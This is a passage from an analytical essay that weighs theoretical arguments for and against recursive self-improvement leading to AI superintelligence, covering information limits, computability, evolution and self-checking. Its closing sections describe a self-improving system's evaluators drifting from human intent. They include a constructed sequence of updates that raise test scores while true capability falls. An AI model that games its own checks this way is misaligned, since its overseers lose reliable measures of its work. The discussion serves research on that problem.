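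The theorem can also support the opposite forecast. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues also use it to argue that no intelligence is general. They point out that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, plays badly compared with a chess program. But they conclude that developers should build systems that can learn to exceed people at every important task. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, object that a brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains never have enough. Neither side thinks specialisation keeps machines below the human level.

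Chollet now makes a different argument. In March 2026 posts quoted by the economist Noah Smith on his blog Noahpinion, Chollet describes intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper bound. He compares improving it to making a ball rounder, which can't go much further once the ball is nearly a sphere. He thinks individual people are not quite at the bound, and that they can get most of a computer's advantages in speed and memory from external tools. He is still pursuing general machine intelligence and, according to the notes for a 2026 episode of the podcast Lightcone, is trying to work out how to build intelligence from first principles.

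The no free lunch theorems count against this newer view. Towell points out in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* that a method can be close to optimal only for some class of problems, and that evolution tuned human minds to problems with a handful of parts. A person can write 500 variables in a notebook but consider only a few of them at once. AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes, considers far more interactions at once. Smith adds that companies can run more copies of an AI system by building data centres, so machines could achieve much more than people even if no single copy were much cleverer.

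Chollet may still be right about some fields. Smith cites the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections, because too much depends on chance. But a limit on forecasting elections doesn't imply a similar limit in mathematics or engineering.

### Can a program exceed what people put into it?

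Robert Marks, Dembski's co-author, argues in his 2022 book *Non-Computable You* that programs cannot be creative, and that an AI system would have to be creative to write a better one. The idea is an old one. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned computer could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Put in terms of information, the argument is:

1. A program's output depends entirely on its code and its data.
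2. Processing cannot add information about the world that the code and data lacked.
3. People supplied both the code and the data.
4. So neither an AI system nor any successor that it writes can know more than people put in.

The second premise is correct because it follows from the data-processing inequality. *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems* (2026) applies the same limit to standards of correctness. If a system alone decides what counts as correct, its output can't contain more information about an outside standard than the system started with.

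The third premise is false once the system can run experiments, because some of its data then comes from the world. Even with fixed data, the conclusion doesn't follow, because people can give the system a large number without knowing its prime factors.

The argument would also rule out human science. A human genome can hold at most about 800 megabytes of information, and no one from outside taught humanity physics. Yudkowsky remarks that civilisation taught itself by a sort of self-play. The inequality applies to any process that draws conclusions from data, whether or not a computer could carry it out, so it would not help Marks to reply that human minds are not computers, which is the main claim of his book. People learned physics without violating the inequality, by observing the world and working out the consequences, and a machine can do both.

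### Yampolskiy's limits on self-improving software

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, collected a wider range of obstacles in 2015. Three of them make the following argument:

1. Every program needs hardware, and physics limits how fast any hardware can compute.
2. No general procedure can determine whether one arbitrary program is more intelligent than another, so a system cannot reliably check its successors.
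3. If a program rewrites itself *n* times without outside input, its shortest description grows by no more than about log₂ *n* bits, as the computer scientist Matt Mahoney had argued.
4. So self-improvement must end somewhere, and without outside input it gains very little knowledge on the way.

Physical limits on intelligence exist, but they are far above the level of the human brain. For example, nerve signals travel at about 100 metres per second at best, and light travels three million times as fast.

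Mahoney's bound is on description length, which is the wrong measure of self-improvement. As with the artificial worlds, a program's starting state and the number of steps are enough to recreate the result. Training therefore added almost nothing to the shortest description of AlphaZero's network, yet it produced a player that no human can beat. The program gained the result of a long computation, and description length does not measure that gain.

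The second premise is the serious one, because a system that cannot tell whether its successor is better cannot direct its own improvement. Yampolskiy does not conclude that superintelligence is impossible. He is among the researchers most worried about it and has argued at length that people could not control it.

### Does self-modification stay at one level of computability?

Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, proves a limit that holds even for a system that rewrites its own evaluator and its own method of improvement. It concerns the yes-or-no questions that a system can answer correctly for every input, with unlimited time and memory. Let *A* be any source of answers that the system may consult, and let C(*A*) be the set of tasks that some program with access to *A* can decide. The argument is:

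1. Each change that the system makes to itself is a computation that uses nothing beyond *A*.
2. One fixed program with access to *A* can simulate the entire history of changes and then run the result.
3. So any task that the system can eventually decide was already in C(*A*).
4. Self-modification alone therefore never lifts a system to a higher level of computability.

For example, an ordinary program cannot rewrite itself into one that determines, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. It would need a new source of answers to do that.

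This theorem is sound, but it has hardly any bearing on superintelligence, because even the lowest level is very broad. With no outside source, C(*A*) contains every task that any computer could decide, including perfect play in chess and Go, so a beginner's chess program and a superintelligence could both belong to it. Lu gives the example of an agent that keeps adding answers to a stored table, and so can answer more and more questions quickly, forever, without leaving its level. He states that the result sets no upper limit on practical improvement.

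The theorem also applies to training by people. A program can store any finite set of training answers, so a fixed dataset cannot raise a model's level. Developers have still made useful progress, so staying at one level does not prevent it.

*A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems* combines Lu's theorem with the information inequality and the limits on self-verification. It argues that no system can gain information about correctness without a new source of answers while also judging itself with complete reliability. But it adds that this is an upper bound and does not rule out growth in capability. A sceptic could still claim that human minds do things no computer can, but that objection would apply to computers in general and would need separate evidence.

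### Evolution as an existence proof

The opposing case is that natural selection produced human minds without foresight. Engineers can use selection and also plan, so they should be able to build a mind of that level.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined a weakness in this argument in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Anyone who asks how likely evolution is to produce intelligence must live on a planet where it did. Even if only one suitable planet in a billion were lucky enough to succeed, the people there would still find that evolution had produced intelligence in their own history.

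Whether this objection works depends on how we should reason from our own existence. Suppose that intelligence evolves on one in ten suitable planets according to one theory, and on one in a billion according to another. Under the *self-indication assumption*, we should weight each theory in proportion to the number of observers it predicts. Our existence then favours the first theory by 100 million to one, and the objection fails. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, we should reason as if we were picked at random from the observers who actually exist. Both theories imply that these observers will find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, so our existence gives us no reason to prefer either theory.

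Philosophers still disagree about these assumptions, so Shulman and Bostrom also looked for evidence that would help under the less favourable one. Octopuses and crows became fairly intelligent independently of our ancestors. The selection effect does not explain this, because human observers could exist without clever octopuses or crows. Their evolution therefore suggests that this much intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve.

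The physicist Brandon Carter had shown that if evolution must pass several very unlikely steps within a limited period, they tend to be spread evenly over that period on the rare planets where all of them happen. Four such steps in five billion years would be about a billion years apart on average. Getting from the first nervous systems to humans took only about 600 million years, so it probably didn't involve many such steps. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that one can answer the objection wholly or at least partly, depending on which assumption is right. However, neither octopuses nor crows developed anything like human language, so they don't provide an independent test of the last part of the path to human intelligence.

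An existence proof does not show that anyone can afford to repeat the process. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated what it would cost to rerun evolution on computers. She assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, each with a nervous system performing about 10⁴ operations per second, like a small worm's. A billion years is roughly 10¹⁶ seconds, so the total comes to

10²¹ × 10⁴ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ operations.

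The largest AI training runs of 2025 used less than 10²⁷ operations, at most one part in 100 trillion of Cotra's estimate, which also leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' surroundings. Cotra gave only a 10% weight to the possibility that developers would need so much computation, and the estimate is now mainly of historical interest because language models were developed with far less.

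Yampolskiy reached a compatible conclusion in his 2018 survey *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* He observed that nobody had evolved non-trivial software from scratch without human help, and he attributed this to the amount of computation required. AlphaEvolve does not contradict him, since it starts with a program that a person wrote and a language model trained on human work. But it does show that a search can avoid some of that computation by starting from the results of earlier searches.

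Evolution is therefore a counterexample to the claim that only a process with a goal can produce intelligence. It is much weaker evidence about self-improvement beyond the human level, because it has produced nothing more intelligent than humans.

### What does each improvement buy?

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky considers progress beyond the human level. He asks how much a system gains by using its intelligence to improve its own design. This gain matters in the same way as the number of further fissions each fission triggers in a nuclear reactor. If that number averages less than one, the reaction dies out, and if it averages more than one, the reaction grows.

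His evidence includes the evolution of our ancestors, whose brains roughly tripled in size within a few million years. If each gain in intelligence had made the next one much harder to find, this growth should have slowed sharply. Our ancestors also never used their growing intelligence to redesign their own brains, whereas an AI system could work on its own design.

This is suggestive, but selection for intelligence may also have grown stronger as our ancestors began to compete more with one another. In that case, each gain would have taken more selection than the last, even though growth was steady. Chess programs, which Yudkowsky also discusses, are just as hard to interpret. They gained a roughly constant number of rating points each time computing power doubled. This looks like steady progress when measured in rating points, but like rapidly diminishing returns when measured against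 computing power. Yudkowsky treats the question as open and asks both sides to write down the curve they believe in, so that historical evidence could refute it.

None of the sceptical theorems determines the shape of this curve, and we can infer little from them about its height. The second point is easy to miss when people use "recursive" and "unbounded" interchangeably.

In their paper on introspection, Zhang and colleagues describe Yampolskiy's three levels at which a program can change itself. It may merely modify itself, as some computer viruses do to avoid detection. It may improve its performance within a fixed framework, with diminishing returns. Or it may improve its ability to improve, which could start an unlimited feedback loop. But the total gain from such a loop can also be limited. In Chalmers's example, gains start at 10% and halve each time, so the total never exceeds about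 21% even though every gain helps to produce the next. Conversely, improvement can continue forever without such a loop, as in Lu's growing table, where the agent keeps adding useful answers without getting any better at adding them.

Superintelligence requires neither property. It is a finite distance above human ability, so a process with a ceiling could reach it if the ceiling were high enough. A sceptic needs to show that the ceiling is below superintelligence, and no theorem so far establishes how high the ceiling is.

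A system might also have to reach a minimum level before it can keep improving. John von Neumann held that machines below a critical complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build more complex ones. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that a self-improving AI system faces a similar threshold, and must be able to simulate its own workings and use the results to change itself. They find no evidence that current language models can do this fully. If the conjecture is right, engineers would have to build this ability, and the mathematics behind the conjecture proves that programs with it can exist.

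### Is open-endedness enough?

Hughes and colleagues claim that any superintelligence must be open-ended, because a system far beyond people should keep making discoveries that are new to human observers and that they can learn from. This is plausible for a system whose purpose is research. It is less convincing as a strict requirement, because a system could surpass people at nearly all intellectual work and then stop improving, so that a patient enough observer would eventually find nothing new in its output. Its discoveries might also be too difficult for people to learn from, as aircraft designs are for the mouse in the paper's example.

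Open-endedness is clearly not sufficient for superintelligence. By their definition, AlphaGo was open-ended for human experts, but it could only play Go. Natural selection produced new forms for more than three billion years before any species could do mathematics, and nothing guaranteed that one ever would. To reach superintelligence in a reasonable time, a system must also judge which novelties are worth building on.

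### Can a system improve its own evaluator?

Developers can give a self-improving AI system a goal and a set of tests, and the theorems about blind search then no longer apply to it. A more important problem than the limits in those theorems arises when the system becomes too capable for its tests to measure further improvement. It then needs better tests, and if it writes them itself, they may drift away from what people wanted the old ones to measure.

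*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows why no automatic test for improvement can be perfect. Suppose a program succeeds if it prints 1, the current program prints 0, and a checker must accept or reject every proposed replacement. One possible replacement contains a copy of the checker, runs it on its own code and does the opposite of what the verdict implies. If the checker accepts this replacement, it prints 0 and is no improvement. If the checker rejects it, it prints 1, so the checker has missed a real improvement. A classical theorem by Stephen Kleene guarantees that such a program exists for every checker.

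Keeping the checker secret makes the troublesome program harder to find but does not remove it. Letting the checker use random numbers does not help either. A checker that requires a mathematical proof, as in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, never approves a false improvement, but it fails to approve infinitely many real ones.

Moser and colleagues stress that these are worst cases and do not rule out self-improvement. A checker with a time limit and a finite list of candidate replacements can run them all. A replacement that tried to run the whole checker inside itself would run out of time and fail. The checker is then reliable, but only about what a candidate does within the time limit.

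That gap is enough to cause trouble even without a program designed to deceive. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which every step raises the test score and lowers the true score. With six tasks, it looks like this:

| Program | Solved in time (test score) | Solved too late to count | Failed | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
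| After update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Each update makes the program faster at one task but removes its ability to do another. The checker works correctly at every step, yet the program ends up half as capable. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss, much as the public leaderboard revealed that the development score in A-Evolve-Training was misleading. But someone or something has to decide when to run the longer test and what to include in it.

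The history of science shows that people, at least, can improve an evaluator while still measuring the same thing. *Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the philosopher Hasok Chang, describes how they did this with temperature. People first trusted thermometers because the readings mostly agreed with their own sense of warm and cold. They then found that the same lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one, while a thermometer gives it a single reading. So they came to trust the thermometer over the sense that had first justified it, and later used newer instruments to correct the early thermometers. Each new standard had to agree with most of what the old one got right, and with independent facts such as when water boils.

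An AI system could revise its tests in a similar way if it had its own instruments and experiments. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* distinguishes autonomy from isolation. A system could work without people and still be corrected, as long as evidence from the world could prove it wrong. Some designers are already experimenting with evaluators that change. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues mention, evaluators evolve along with the agents they judge, but in separate periods so that the scores do not shift constantly.

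Many of the standards for an AI system depend on what people want, whereas a thermometer can be checked against nature. Lu describes a person who privately chooses one of two goals. If everything the system can observe is otherwise the same in both cases, it cannot work out which goal the person chose, however intelligent it is. One truthful message would give it the answer, and it could then work alone. Real preferences, though, are far more complicated than a single choice, and they change.

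*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* distinguishes checking whether work meets a standard from choosing what is worth checking. Better verifiers help with the checking but don't settle the choice. This distinction matters for whether automated AI research would lead to general superintelligence. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, observes that the AI industry has converged on coding and AI research, and that many people expect general superintelligence to follow soon after. As Salvaggio points out, programs can check answers in coding, and progress there does not show that a system is improving in fields without such checks.
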